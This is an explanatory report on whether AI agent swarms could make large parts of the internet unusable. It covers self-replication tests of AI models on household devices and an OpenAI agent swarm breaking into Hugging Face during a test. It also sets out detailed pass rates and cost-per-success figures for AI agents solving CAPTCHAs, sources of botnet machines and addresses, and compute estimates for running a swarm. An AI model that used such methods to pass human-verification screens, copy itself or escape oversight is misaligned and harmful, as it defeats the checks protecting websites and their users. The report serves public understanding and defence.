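# Whether AI-driven attacks could make large parts of the internet unusable, and what defences against automated agents would involve

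## The claim, and what "unusable" could mean

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks that have agreed to carry one another's traffic. Nobody owns all of it or has ever shut all of it down, but attackers have often knocked out parts of it. A common tool is the botnet, a set of hijacked devices that one party controls remotely. The devices tend to be cheap and badly secured. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) lists Android TV boxes, smart appliances and security cameras, which criminals use to send spam, plant malicious software and flood target companies with bogus traffic.

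A botnet of a few hundred thousand hijacked cameras, all sending data to the same website, can fill its connection or exhaust its server, so that ordinary visitors get no response. *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in March 2026 the US Justice Department, together with German and Canadian authorities, moved against four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices in total. The operators had launched hundreds of thousands of attacks and also rented out access to the devices.

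All of that predates AI agents, programs in which an AI model uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. Since September 2026, people have argued publicly about whether such agents could build a botnet far larger and harder to remove than any so far.

### Amodei's warning

The argument started with an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was published on 12 September 2026. In it, Amodei urged AI companies to slow down and worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He added that this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

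Counting from the day of publication, the window runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027. Amodei expects agents to gain the ability to make large parts of the internet unusable during that time. They might never use it, so the absence of such an attack by the end of the window would not refute him. This makes his warning harder to test than the headlines about it suggest.

Amodei gave two grounds for his warning. He thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. He warns of a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment, meaning a similar tendency to pursue things its developers never asked for. He is extrapolating from behaviour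 that has already been observed, but how much more skill to expect in six or twelve months depends on how far one trusts his reading of the pace of progress. It also follows that the agents themselves would control this botnet, whereas a criminal controls an ordinary one.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied within hours. His post, quoted in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026), agrees that AI companies "need to pace the frontier" and promises to give outside evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI, but it doesn't mention a botnet. Security specialists were more critical. In an interview for *The agents that could take over the internet — or not* (Sabin, 2026), Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that anyone can invent such plots if they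 don't have to show how to get from the concept to reality. His complaint about the missing steps was fair, because Amodei had offered few specifics.

Anthropic supplied some of them a month later, on 12 October, when Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small AI models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices with no human help. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and a rough measure of its size) got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when stringing them together. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence, in a simplified setting from which the researchers had removed some security measures. If small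 models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to reach that level by the end of 2026, before Amodei's window opens. They also expect a botnet of self-copying models to grow slowly, doubling over a period of days, and to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to attack, such as the command servers that police and companies often seize to break up botnets. This is probably the best available explanation of what "persistent" means.

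Reactions to the October post were more mixed than those to the essay. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but its likelihood was unknown: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have started to worry around the summer of 2027, still within Amodei's window. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech has studied worms (malicious software that copies itself between machines without human help) since the early 2000s, and he also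 expects self-replicating models to appear. But he pointed out that Anthropic's test network was emulated and trivially easy to enter, and he called it "a completely open question" whether real self-replicating models would have the consequences Anthropic describes.

The experiments therefore support one part of the warning, that a model could spread over cheap devices by itself. They do not bear on the word "entire" or on the damage figure. On 30 November, Amodei returned to the subject of pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out principles for AI legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), these include independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build the next one.

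### What "take over" would mean

Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the mobile-security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the entire internet is nearly impossible and very expensive, even for AI agents. She added that one should ask what "take over" means operationally.

Hardly anyone defends the claim that AI-driven attacks could take control of every network and device. The people who side with Amodei describe something smaller. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could do "many billions in damage today", and that they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have worldwide effects. Jack Nelson of Ivanti, a software company, spoke of "meaningful disruption" from thousands of agents making decisions that are only good enough. Much of the disagreement is between people who deny total control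 and people who predict broad disruption, so both groups could be right.

Disruption is also what matters to somebody trying to book a doctor's appointment. How much of the internet an attacker must control to block the booking depends on the systems between the patient and the booking page.

### The path of one page request

Suppose someone at home opens the town library's catalogue on a laptop. The request goes through the home router to the **access provider**, the company that sells the household its connection. The provider assigns the household an internet address, a number to which replies can be sent. Addresses of the older, still common type are scarce, so many providers, especially mobile ones, put many customers behind one shared address. The access provider can cut off a household, for example because a camera there is part of a botnet. It can also block traffic to particular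 destinations, as courts and governments in many countries order providers to do. It cannot easily single out individual pages, because encryption hides nearly everything except the destination.

The laptop has the library's name and must find the matching address through **name lookup** (DNS). It queries a lookup service, which the access provider usually runs, and that service fetches the answer from a server that holds the official record for the library's name. Many organisations pay a specialist company to keep that record. The operator of either the lookup service or the server holding the record can withhold the answer, and the registry in charge of an ending such as .org can delete the name. Most people will then be unable to find the library's server, even if it is working normally.

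An attack in 2016 had this effect on a large scale. Criminals built a botnet called Mirai out of home routers and cameras and aimed it at Sony's PlayStation Network. Engadget recounts that in the process they hit Dyn, one of the largest lookup companies in the United States. Amazon, GitHub, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter went offline for many users across the US and parts of Europe, though none of them was the target.

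Once the laptop has an address, **routing** carries its request from the access provider's network into others. Each network operator announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and routers pass the data to whichever neighbour offers the preferred route. An operator can ignore a neighbour's announcements, or discard all data going to or from a range of addresses. Blocking at this level is crude because the operator has little besides addresses to go by. If it discards everything addressed to a flooded website to protect its other customers, legitimate visitors can't reach the site either, which is what the attacker wanted.

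For many sites, the address that came back from the lookup belongs to a **content delivery network**, a company whose servers stand in front of many websites, answering visitors and filtering attacks. If one of these servers has a recent copy of the catalogue page, it sends that copy and the request goes no further. The content delivery network normally decrypts what it receives, so it has much more information for judging a request than the companies earlier on the route, such as which page the visitor wants, what kind of browser the visitor appears to use, and how many requests the same address made in the past minute. It can refuse a single request, delay it, or show a human-verification screen, which is any check a website uses to let people in and keep automated programs out. The best-known kind is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for machines.

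Otherwise the request goes on to the library's server, which is now often rented from a **cloud provider**, a company that rents out computers, storage and network addresses over the internet. The library can set rules about whom to turn away, and the cloud provider can suspend the library's account or filter the traffic that reaches it. An attacker can also rent machines from the same provider, which can refuse the order or shut the machines down.

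Blocking is most precise at the far end of this path from the visitor, where somebody can inspect a request before refusing it. Closer to the visitor, a block affects whole households, websites or ranges of addresses. Shared addresses make blocking less precise at every point, because a block on one misbehaving customer also blocks everyone else using that address.

### Outage, hijacking and lockout

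People who call the internet "unusable" may have any of three conditions in mind, and different evidence would establish each.

In an outage, services stop answering, which anyone can detect by trying to connect from many places and counting the failures. The cause is harder to establish. In November 2026 disruptions hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a contact's theory that a superintelligence might be behind them, but said he was 98 per cent certain that they were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that investigations pointed to a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft. To attribute an outage to AI agents, investigators would need traffic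 records that show a flood, or traces of an intruder in the component that failed, and some reason to think that an AI model and not a person was directing the attack.

Hijacking means that an intruder has taken control of machines or wiped them. Signs of control include a program the owner never installed or connections to an unknown controller, while wiped machines stay offline until someone repairs them. The internet can keep working even when hijacking happens on an enormous scale. The 3 million devices in the four botnets of March 2026 mostly kept recording video and carrying their owners' traffic, and a hijacker who wants to use a device has good reason to keep it online. Much smaller botnets can still cause serious disruption. Mirai had a little over 600,000 devices at its peak, according to 凤凰网, a tiny share of everything connected, but its operators made some of the best-known sites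 in the world unreachable for a time. The number of infected devices is therefore a poor guide to how much of the internet people can use.

In a lockout, sites are running and under their owners' control, but people cannot use them. Automated visitors may have taken all the appointments or most of the server's time, or the defences may be blocking people along with the machines. The evidence would be the automated share of requests, the proportion of real people who fail or abandon a verification screen, and the number of households behind blocked IP addresses. Lockout is the hardest of these conditions to measure because, in a server's records, a person blocked by mistake looks much like a program blocked correctly.

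A small instance occurred in October 2026, when researchers using an AI model found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that a large share of websites depend on. An attacker could use such a flaw to take control of the computer running a site. In *The Hackening*, the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) quotes a post saying that some owners switched their websites off until the repair was ready. Visitors could not use those sites, just as if an attack had succeeded. Another post quoted there, by the former OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam, asks whether "internet lockdowns" might follow within a couple of months. Achiam's post is a question on social media rather than a forecast, but it fits what thezvi had heard at a small conference the week before, where many people expected the internet to become severely hostile within 6 to 12 months.

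It is unclear from Amodei's damage figure which condition he means. Outages have the most visible costs, but even those can be modest for a single victim: Sony estimated that the 2016 attack cost it about $2.7 million in net revenue. Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars would require a very large number of victims, or losses that last far longer.

### From a verification screen to a blocked address

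The most likely way for AI agents to make large parts of the internet unusable has four stages. First, agents get past the checks that websites use to keep out automated programs. Second, they use the accounts they gain, along with devices they break into, to gather machines and internet addresses. Third, they use these to flood sites, spread a worm or disable a service that many others depend on. Fourth, the people who run networks and websites respond with blocks that also shut out some ordinary users.

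Not every stage is necessary. Hijacking a badly secured camera doesn't require solving a puzzle, so an attacker who relies on hijacked devices can skip the screens. Blocking can also begin before much harm has occurred, as it did with the PHP flaws, or merely because agents pass screens so well that site owners stop trusting the screens.

The critics' two main objections concern how hard it is to gather machines and how far the harm could spread. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Sabin that a swarm needs models and computing power, which ordinary botnets can do without. Dhamani argues that the internet runs on too many different networks and technologies for one takeover. Neither objection gives much reassurance about lockout, since site owners can shut people out when they only expect an attack.

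## How screens for humans work, and how often AI agents pass them

A visitor to the library's catalogue might see a human-verification screen, which usually combines a puzzle with a risk score. Software calculates the score in the background from the visitor's browser, internet address and behaviour, and the score usually determines whether a puzzle appears.

A puzzle works only if machines are worse than people at seeing or reasoning, but a risk score can work even against a very capable machine, as long as the machine leaves different traces from a person, such as a browser with no history or a mouse pointer that moves too smoothly.

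### From a click to a picture grid

Google's reCAPTCHA is the most common screen. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, inspected 200 of the most popular websites and found it on 68 of them. Slider puzzles and distorted text were the next most common, found on 14 websites each.

In the best-known version, the visitor clicks a box labelled "I'm not a robot". According to *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026), Google's software then examines the browser's characteristics, browsing history and cookies, which are small files that websites store in the browser. A visitor with a good reputation, such as someone signed in to an old Google account, gets a tick at once. Anyone else has to solve a picture puzzle. Some puzzles show nine photos, and the visitor selects every one that contains a given object, such as a fire hydrant.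 Others divide a single photo into sixteen squares, and the visitor selects every square that contains part of the object. Google may show several puzzles in a row, and a visitor who takes more than about two minutes has to start again.

A newer version of reCAPTCHA runs invisibly and gives each visitor a score from 0.0 (very suspicious) to 1.0 (very likely human). The website's owner chooses the minimum score to accept. A higher minimum stops more bots, but also more people. Visitors who score below the minimum may then be given a picture test.

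Some screens also record how the visitor solves the puzzle. In a slider puzzle, the visitor drags a piece into a gap while the software checks the timing and accuracy of the drag. A program can put the piece in the right place and still fail because it didn't move the piece the way a person would.

### How long earlier puzzles lasted

Distorted letters, the oldest common puzzle, were effective for roughly a decade. Computer scientists described CAPTCHAs in 2003, and Searles and colleagues report that by 2014 automated tools could read the letters with over 99 per cent accuracy. Photo puzzles were effective for less time. In 2016 Suphannee Sivakorn and two colleagues published a program that solved about 71 per cent of reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles, in 19 seconds each.

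Searles and colleagues then paid 1,400 online workers to solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared their results with those of the best published attacks. People took 9 to 15 seconds to solve distorted text, which a program could read in under a second. On hCaptcha, a competitor of Google's reCAPTCHA, people were right 71 to 81 per cent of the time and the best program 98 per cent. On reCAPTCHA's pictures, people were right 81 per cent of the time and a program 85 per cent, and they took similar times.

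This comparison is rough. The figures for programs come from other papers, which used different samples of puzzles. For distorted text, the researchers measured accuracy by how often participants agreed with each other, and agreement rose from 65 to 85 per cent once they ignored capitalisation. They also list people as only 71 to 85 per cent accurate at clicking the reCAPTCHA box, but elsewhere the study gives the same percentages as the share of participants who got through with a click alone. The others probably made no mistake, and Google's software sent them on to the picture puzzles.

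A year later, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) at ETH Zurich reported in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* that image-recognition software could solve 100 per cent of the picture-grid puzzles. They found no significant difference in how many puzzles people and bots had to solve before passing, so the puzzles no longer did much to tell them apart. Cookies and browsing history seemed to matter far more.

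The Zurich program needed about 14,000 labelled training pictures and could recognise only 13 kinds of object. Sivakorn and Gottlieb did no training. They ran two free image-recognition models on an ordinary laptop and tested them in 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions, on demonstration pages and real login pages. They started each session in a fresh browser with no history so that reCAPTCHA would always show pictures, but they also hid some signs of automation. They passed 463 sessions, or 92.6 per cent. A successful session typically took three puzzles and 57 seconds.

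The same models had done much worse on stored puzzles, with 58 per cent correct on the nine photos and 43.5 per cent on the sixteen squares. They did better in live sessions because Google tolerates small errors that the researchers' scoring did not, and because a live session allows many attempts. If a program solves 43.5 per cent of puzzles and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.565⁵, or about 94 per cent.

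The program passed 99.5 per cent of sessions that had only the nine-photo puzzle, but 86 to 88 per cent of those in which at least half of the puzzles had sixteen squares. This may be because the models were worse at the sixteen-square puzzle, as they were offline, or because Google gives harder puzzles to visitors it already distrusts.

### AI agents on newer puzzles

Those programs each handled only a few kinds of picture. An AI agent meets a screen in the middle of another task, so it has to work out what the page requires, click or drag in the right place and submit the answer. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested agents on 225 puzzles of 20 types. People solved 93.3 per cent at the first attempt. The best agent, which used OpenAI's model o3, solved 40 per cent, and no other agent solved more than 25 per cent.

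Some of that weakness came from the software connecting the model to the web page. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 25 per cent of the puzzles in the original test. *CaptchaAgent* (2026) reports 46.8 per cent for the same model on the same benchmark, using software that examines the picture in more detail and checks the result.

Newer models also helped agents pass. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were passing 100 per cent of the puzzles that ask for a particular animal and 80 to 90 per cent of "Bingo" puzzles, in which the visitor swaps two cells of a picture grid to complete a row. Both types appear in the benchmark that agents had mostly failed in May 2025, so some of its puzzles stopped being useful against agents within about nine months.

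Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed recent comparison, in *CaptchaArena*. They generated new puzzles of 20 types and gave each system the same 4,000. The models received only screenshots and had to choose exact points to click. Two people using the same interface solved 94.1 per cent. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 69.2 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 55.6 per cent and GPT-5.4 49.4 per cent.

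The averages conceal enormous differences between puzzles. GPT-5.4 solved only 20 per cent of the Bingo puzzles, for example, while Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 93.5 per cent. On five of the 20 types, at least one system did better than the people. The largest gaps were in these two tasks:

- **Selecting patches.** The solver must select exactly the right patches in a picture with a grid over it. People succeeded 73.5 per cent of the time, and the best system 12.5 per cent.
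- **Adding up dice.** The solver must type the total shown by several dice in one picture. People succeeded 83 per cent of the time, and the best system 22.5 per cent.

AI systems also did poorly on sliders at first, with none solving more than 44 per cent, while people solved 99.5 per cent. But a model that Zhang and colleagues trained solved 91 per cent when it could try each slider five times. Sliders would therefore give little protection to a website that allows several tries.

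The model they trained is small, at 9 billion parameters, and open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its files and run it on their own hardware. Someone who does this doesn't have to pay an AI company for each puzzle, and no AI company can cut them off. Before training, the model solved only 11.4 per cent of the puzzles, mainly because it rarely pressed the submit button. Afterwards it solved 71.7 per cent, slightly more than the best commercial model in the comparison.

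All of these results depend on the answer alone. Agents have had more trouble with screens that also judge behaviour. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, at 90 per cent. The researchers then added rules to eight of the types about how the agent clicked, dragged and moved through the puzzle. On those types, Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 88 to 23.8 per cent, GPT-5.4's from 65.8 to 26.3 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 71.3 to 45 per cent. The rules are much simpler than the detection systems of real services, and judging them as a defence would also require knowing how many people they reject.

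Even this advantage may be temporary. Song, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* that GPT-5.5 passed 80 per cent of puzzles with such behavioural checks when it used software they had designed for the purpose, compared with 27 to 67 per cent with other agent software.

Designers can still invent puzzles that defeat agents. Liu and colleagues made 27 new types, with tasks such as counting holes, judging shadows and recognising shapes that are visible only when they move. People solved 98.8 per cent of the puzzles, while the best agent, using GPT-5.2, solved 5.9 per cent. The gap is partly due to selection, because they kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved less than 30 per cent of a sample and people solved more than 90 per cent. But models that played no part in the selection did about as badly, so the weakness isn't limited to one model.

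| Benchmark | Date | Puzzles | People | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open CaptchaWorld* | May 2025 | 20 types | 93.3% | 40% (o3) |
| Liu and colleagues | February 2026 | 27 new types, chosen to defeat agents | 98.8% | 5.9% (GPT-5.2) |
| *HLL*, answer only | June 2026 | 10 types | – | 90% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| *HLL*, behaviour too | June 2026 | 8 types | – | 45% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Zhang and colleagues | September 2026 | 20 types | 94.1% | 71.7% (their own small model) |

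It is hard to predict how long the new puzzles will remain effective. Liu and colleagues can generate an almost unlimited number of them, each with an answer that a computer can check, and they argue that this makes it harder for a model to memorise solutions. But Zhang and colleagues trained their model on large numbers of puzzles that were also checked automatically, and an attacker who obtained or imitated the generator could probably do the same with the new puzzles.

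### ChatGPT agent and the Cloudflare checkbox

In the best-known case of an agent passing a real screen, the screen was a checkbox rather than a puzzle. In July 2025 a Reddit user posted screenshots of ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks in a browser. While converting a file, it clicked a checkbox labelled "Verify you are human", reported that the challenge had been successful and went on to the "Convert" button.

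The checkbox belongs to Turnstile, a screen run by Cloudflare, one of the largest content delivery networks. *ChatGPT agent casually brushes aside I am not a robot CAPTCHA* cites a description of Turnstile as checking mouse movements, the timing of clicks, and the browser's fingerprint, the combination of settings that distinguishes one browser from another. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent casually clicks through "I am not a robot" verification* (2025) points out that the agent had passed the behavioural screening that decides whether a picture puzzle appears. The episode is therefore evidence about risk scores, but not about whether the agent could have solved a puzzle.

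The episode isn't strong evidence either, because other users reported that the agent had failed such checks, and a few screenshots can't establish a pass rate. Willison's *ChatGPT agent's user-agent* (2025), which examined the agent's requests a week later, found that each one includes technical information identifying the agent. Cloudflare's software might have misclassified the agent as human, or it might have recognised a known product and let it through, as some websites now do for signed agents, which identify themselves cryptographically. The OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025) classes the episode as a hazard, meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm but had not yet done so.

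### What it costs to pass a screen

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so a screen works more like a price than a wall. If each attempt succeeds with the same probability, the average number of attempts needed is one divided by that probability. This gives

cost per success = cost per attempt / pass rate.

Halligan, a solver from 2025, sends puzzles to OpenAI's model GPT-4o. According to Sivakorn and Gottlieb, it solves 60.7 per cent of puzzles across 26 types and costs 2.4 cents per attempt. Each success therefore costs about 4 cents.

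The same formula works for people. Attackers have long paid what Searles and colleagues describe as "sweatshop-like" businesses, whose workers solve CAPTCHAs all day. Searles and colleagues paid their own participants roughly $8 an hour. At that wage, the 31 seconds people needed on average for Liu and colleagues' new puzzles would cost about 7 cents, and the solving businesses presumably pay less.

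| Solver | Puzzle | Cost per attempt | Pass rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halligan | 26 existing types | 2.4 cents | 60.7% | 4 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | reCAPTCHA, nine photos | 15 cents | 95.5% | 16 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | reCAPTCHA, sixteen squares | 27 cents | 50.5% | 53 cents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Liu and colleagues' new types | 1.3 cents | 3.2% | 39 cents |
| GPT-5.2 | Liu and colleagues' new types | about $23 | 5.9% | about $390 |
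| A person at $8 an hour | Liu and colleagues' new types | 7 cents | 98.8% | 7 cents |

The Claude figures come from Sivakorn and Gottlieb, who gave the model only written instructions and stored puzzles. In live sessions, it often ran out of time. The figure for GPT-5.2 is partly a guess. Evaluating the model cost $3,122, and its pass rates for individual puzzle types are all multiples of 20 per cent, which suggests that it attempted five puzzles of each type, or 135 in total, and solved eight.

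Liu and colleagues conclude from such costs that attacking their puzzles would be "financially ruinous". That is true for GPT-5.2, but Gemini 3 Flash's attempts cost so little that each success came to only about 39 cents, even though it solved just one puzzle in 31. Attackers can also hire people, so a puzzle that people can solve in half a minute will never cost an attacker much more than half a minute of somebody's wages, however badly AI models do.

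Whether any of these prices stops an attacker depends on how much the attacker earns by passing the screen. A spammer who earned 25 cents from each fake account would make a profit using Halligan or a hired person, but would lose money using Claude Sonnet 5 on the sixteen-square puzzle. Someone who resells concert tickets at a markup of $50 could afford everything in the table except GPT-5.2. The free models that Sivakorn and Gottlieb ran on a laptop cost almost nothing per success, so the screen those models passed would deter almost nobody who knew about them.

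By the same formula, a website can raise the attacker's cost per success in three ways. It can make the puzzle harder, which lowers the pass rate. It can also make failure expensive. At a pass rate of 3.2 per cent, a solver fails about 30 times for each success, so if the website blocks an address after one failure and a new address costs the attacker a cent, each success costs about 30 cents more. Such limits do much less against a solver that passes 90 per cent of the time, since it fails only once for every nine successes. Finally, the website can raise the cost of every attempt, for instance by requiring the visitor's computer to do a lengthy calculation.

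### What screens cost people

Screens for humans take time to pass. In the study by Searles and colleagues, clicking the reCAPTCHA box took a median of 3.7 seconds, but its picture challenges took 15 to 26 seconds and hCaptcha's took 18 to 32 seconds. Times rose by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would need about 3.6 seconds longer than a 30-year-old.

Some people give up on CAPTCHAs. In a follow-up study, 174 of the 574 people who started (30 per cent) left before the end, although they were being paid to finish. Each had to solve ten CAPTCHAs, more than any normal website would ask for, so the share who would abandon a single one is probably lower. However, among participants asked to create accounts, nearly half of those who left did so before solving the first one. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) studied more than 3,600 people over 13 months as they used reCAPTCHA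 to create accounts and recover passwords, and concluded that websites should stop using this version of reCAPTCHA and similar technology.

CAPTCHAs can be a much greater burden for disabled people. Someone who can't see a picture puzzle needs an alternative, usually a recording of spoken letters or numbers. An older study that Searles and colleagues cite found that audio puzzles took 28.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 seconds for distorted text. Its participants were online workers and employees of a solving service, so blind people's times may be different. The newest puzzles could add to the burden, because many of them depend on shadows, mirrors or movement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for alternatives, but any alternative must also resist machines, or attackers will choose it.

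Screens also mistake people for bots. Websites can't tell from their own records how often this happens, but the study by Searles and colleagues allows a rough estimate, since nearly all its participants were presumably human. Google's reCAPTCHA gave picture puzzles to 15 per cent of participants on its easiest setting and 29 per cent on its strictest. People got about 19 per cent of these puzzles wrong. Multiplying these figures suggests that 3 to 5 per cent of people were given a picture puzzle and failed the first one. They could try again, so fewer would have been shut out altogether. But the participants were experienced internet users, mostly on computers and in the United States, and the risk probably varies from person to person.

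People whose browsers reveal little about them are probably worst off. To make sure they were shown picture puzzles, Sivakorn and Gottlieb used a new browser with no history and no Google account. Someone who has just deleted their cookies or bought a laptop is in the same position. Searles and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that users of Tor, a network that hides people's addresses, get more and harder puzzles. If websites respond to better agents by relying more on reputation, they will turn away more of these people, unless people can prove they are human in some other way, such as with a personhood credential.

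## Where an attacker would get computers and addresses, and how providers could refuse them

An attacker needs machines as well as accounts, and public debate often confuses two kinds. An AI model runs on accelerators, specialised chips that are mostly in data centres and cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The attack itself can come from almost any machine with an internet connection, such as a security camera, a television box or a small rented server.

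Ordinary machines also give an attacker internet addresses. A website can easily block a single address that sends a million requests, but not the same traffic spread across a million addresses. Criminals have had plenty of machines and addresses for years without owning any accelerators. Amodei's critics mostly argue that accelerators are scarce, while people who share his worry tend to point to the abundance of badly secured devices, so the two sides are often discussing different resources.

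### Machines and addresses for an attack

Renting is the simplest way to get a machine. An attacker can open a cloud account under a false name and pay with a stolen card or legitimate funds. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received more than 60 per cent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. Amazon alone held more than 100 million internet addresses by 2020, according to a count by the network engineer Andree Toonk. But a new customer can use only a tiny part of this capacity, because providers limit how many machines an account can start until it has a payment history. An attacker who wants thousands of machines therefore needs many accounts. Getting a sign-up CAPTCHA solved costs only a few cents, so the payment cards are probably the larger expense.

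Stolen credentials avoid those limits, because the account belongs to a real customer who has been paying for years. They are also common. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 22 per cent of the breaches it examined began with the abuse of credentials. Criminals have used such accounts to mine cryptocurrency and run AI models at the owner's expense. They lose access once the owner sees the bill or the provider notices a sudden jump in use.

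Large botnets usually consist of household devices. When Google sued the operators of Badbox 2.0 in July 2025, it said the botnet included more than 10 million Android devices, many of them cheap television boxes that were already infected when their owners bought them. In January 2026 the security company Synthient estimated that another botnet, Kimwolf, had infected more than 2 million devices. These counts are rough; Cloudflare's estimate for the Aisuru botnet in late 2025 was 1 to 4 million. The police operation of March 2026 targeted four botnets, including Aisuru and Kimwolf.

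Badbox 2.0 had infected 10 million devices, only roughly one in 2,000 of all connected devices. The market-research company IoT Analytics counted about 21 billion in 2025, excluding phones and computers.

Residential proxy services send a customer's traffic through household connections, so that it seems to come from ordinary homes. Some proxy companies pay householders a little for this. Others get into homes through code hidden in free apps or cheap gadgets. The US Justice Department said in May 2024 that one such service, 911 S5, had offered criminals more than 19 million addresses over the years, and the largest commercial sellers advertise over 100 million. These figures overstate the number of homes, because internet providers reassign addresses. Proxies supply very little computing power.

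| Source | What the attacker gets | Scale | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud accounts | Fast servers, perhaps accelerators | Three companies have over 60% of the market | The cloud provider |
| Stolen credentials | The same, at the victim's expense | Starting point of 22% of breaches | The account's owner or the provider |
| Hijacked devices | Many weak machines in homes | Up to about 10 million in one botnet | Device makers, access providers, police |
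| Residential proxies | Household addresses | Over 19 million in 911 S5 | The proxy company, app stores, police |

### The computing-power objection

None of those household devices could run a leading AI model. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun calls a self-spreading swarm "completely unrealistic" for this reason in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, an Associated Press story from September 2026 carried by Gulf News. He says the smart versions of today's models need massive data centres just to run, and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them.

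Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute told Sabin that the company behind a commercial model can watch what its customers do and cut them off. An attacker who uses an open-weight model avoids that oversight but still has to pay for computing power. Lee said defenders have never had such clear control over a botnet.

Both arguments can be roughly tested with unusually detailed figures that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published in early 2025 about serving its V3 and R1 models, which are open-weight and have 671 billion parameters each. Over one day, an average of 1,814 accelerators produced 168 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or about 1.9 million per second. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second. At 21 tokens per second, that implies about 93,000 simultaneous streams of text, or 51 per accelerator.

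If each agent counts as one stream, then

accelerators needed = number of agents / 51.

This assumes that an attacker can run the model as efficiently as DeepSeek does, which is generous. It also assumes that agents work with short texts. In DeepSeek's data, the model had about 5,000 tokens of earlier text in memory as it wrote each token, but an agent partway through a long task may have 50,000 or more. If memory is the limit, that makes the requirement about ten times larger. Agents also spend part of their time waiting for other programs to finish, which lowers the requirement, but the table ignores this. It uses DeepSeek's assumption that an accelerator rents for $2 an hour.

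| Simultaneous agents | Accelerators, short texts | Accelerators, long texts | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 200 | $960 to $9,600 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | $96,000 to $960,000 |

An attacker would also need a minimum amount of hardware, because the whole model has to fit in memory before even one agent can run. DeepSeek's model takes up roughly 700 gigabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte accelerators has only 640, so an attacker would need two such servers, or one whose accelerators have more memory.

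On these figures, a thousand agents need between 3 and 25 servers, far fewer than a massive data centre holds. A hundred thousand agents would need something like a massive data centre, with up to 20,000 chips. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, a common Nvidia accelerator about as fast as DeepSeek's chips. 20,000 chips would be little more than 0.1 per cent of that total. Enough hardware therefore exists, but nearly all of it belongs to companies that would notice the loss of 20,000 chips.

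The choice of model is the weakest point in this estimate, because DeepSeek's models from early 2025 are well behind today's best and an attacker might need a larger one. A model with 10 trillion parameters would take about 15 times as much memory just to load. However, Epoch AI has found that models able to run on a single gaming card catch up with the leading models' benchmark scores within about a year. Small models often do worse on long tasks than their scores suggest, but if the trend continues, Thickstun's objection will get weaker during Amodei's window.

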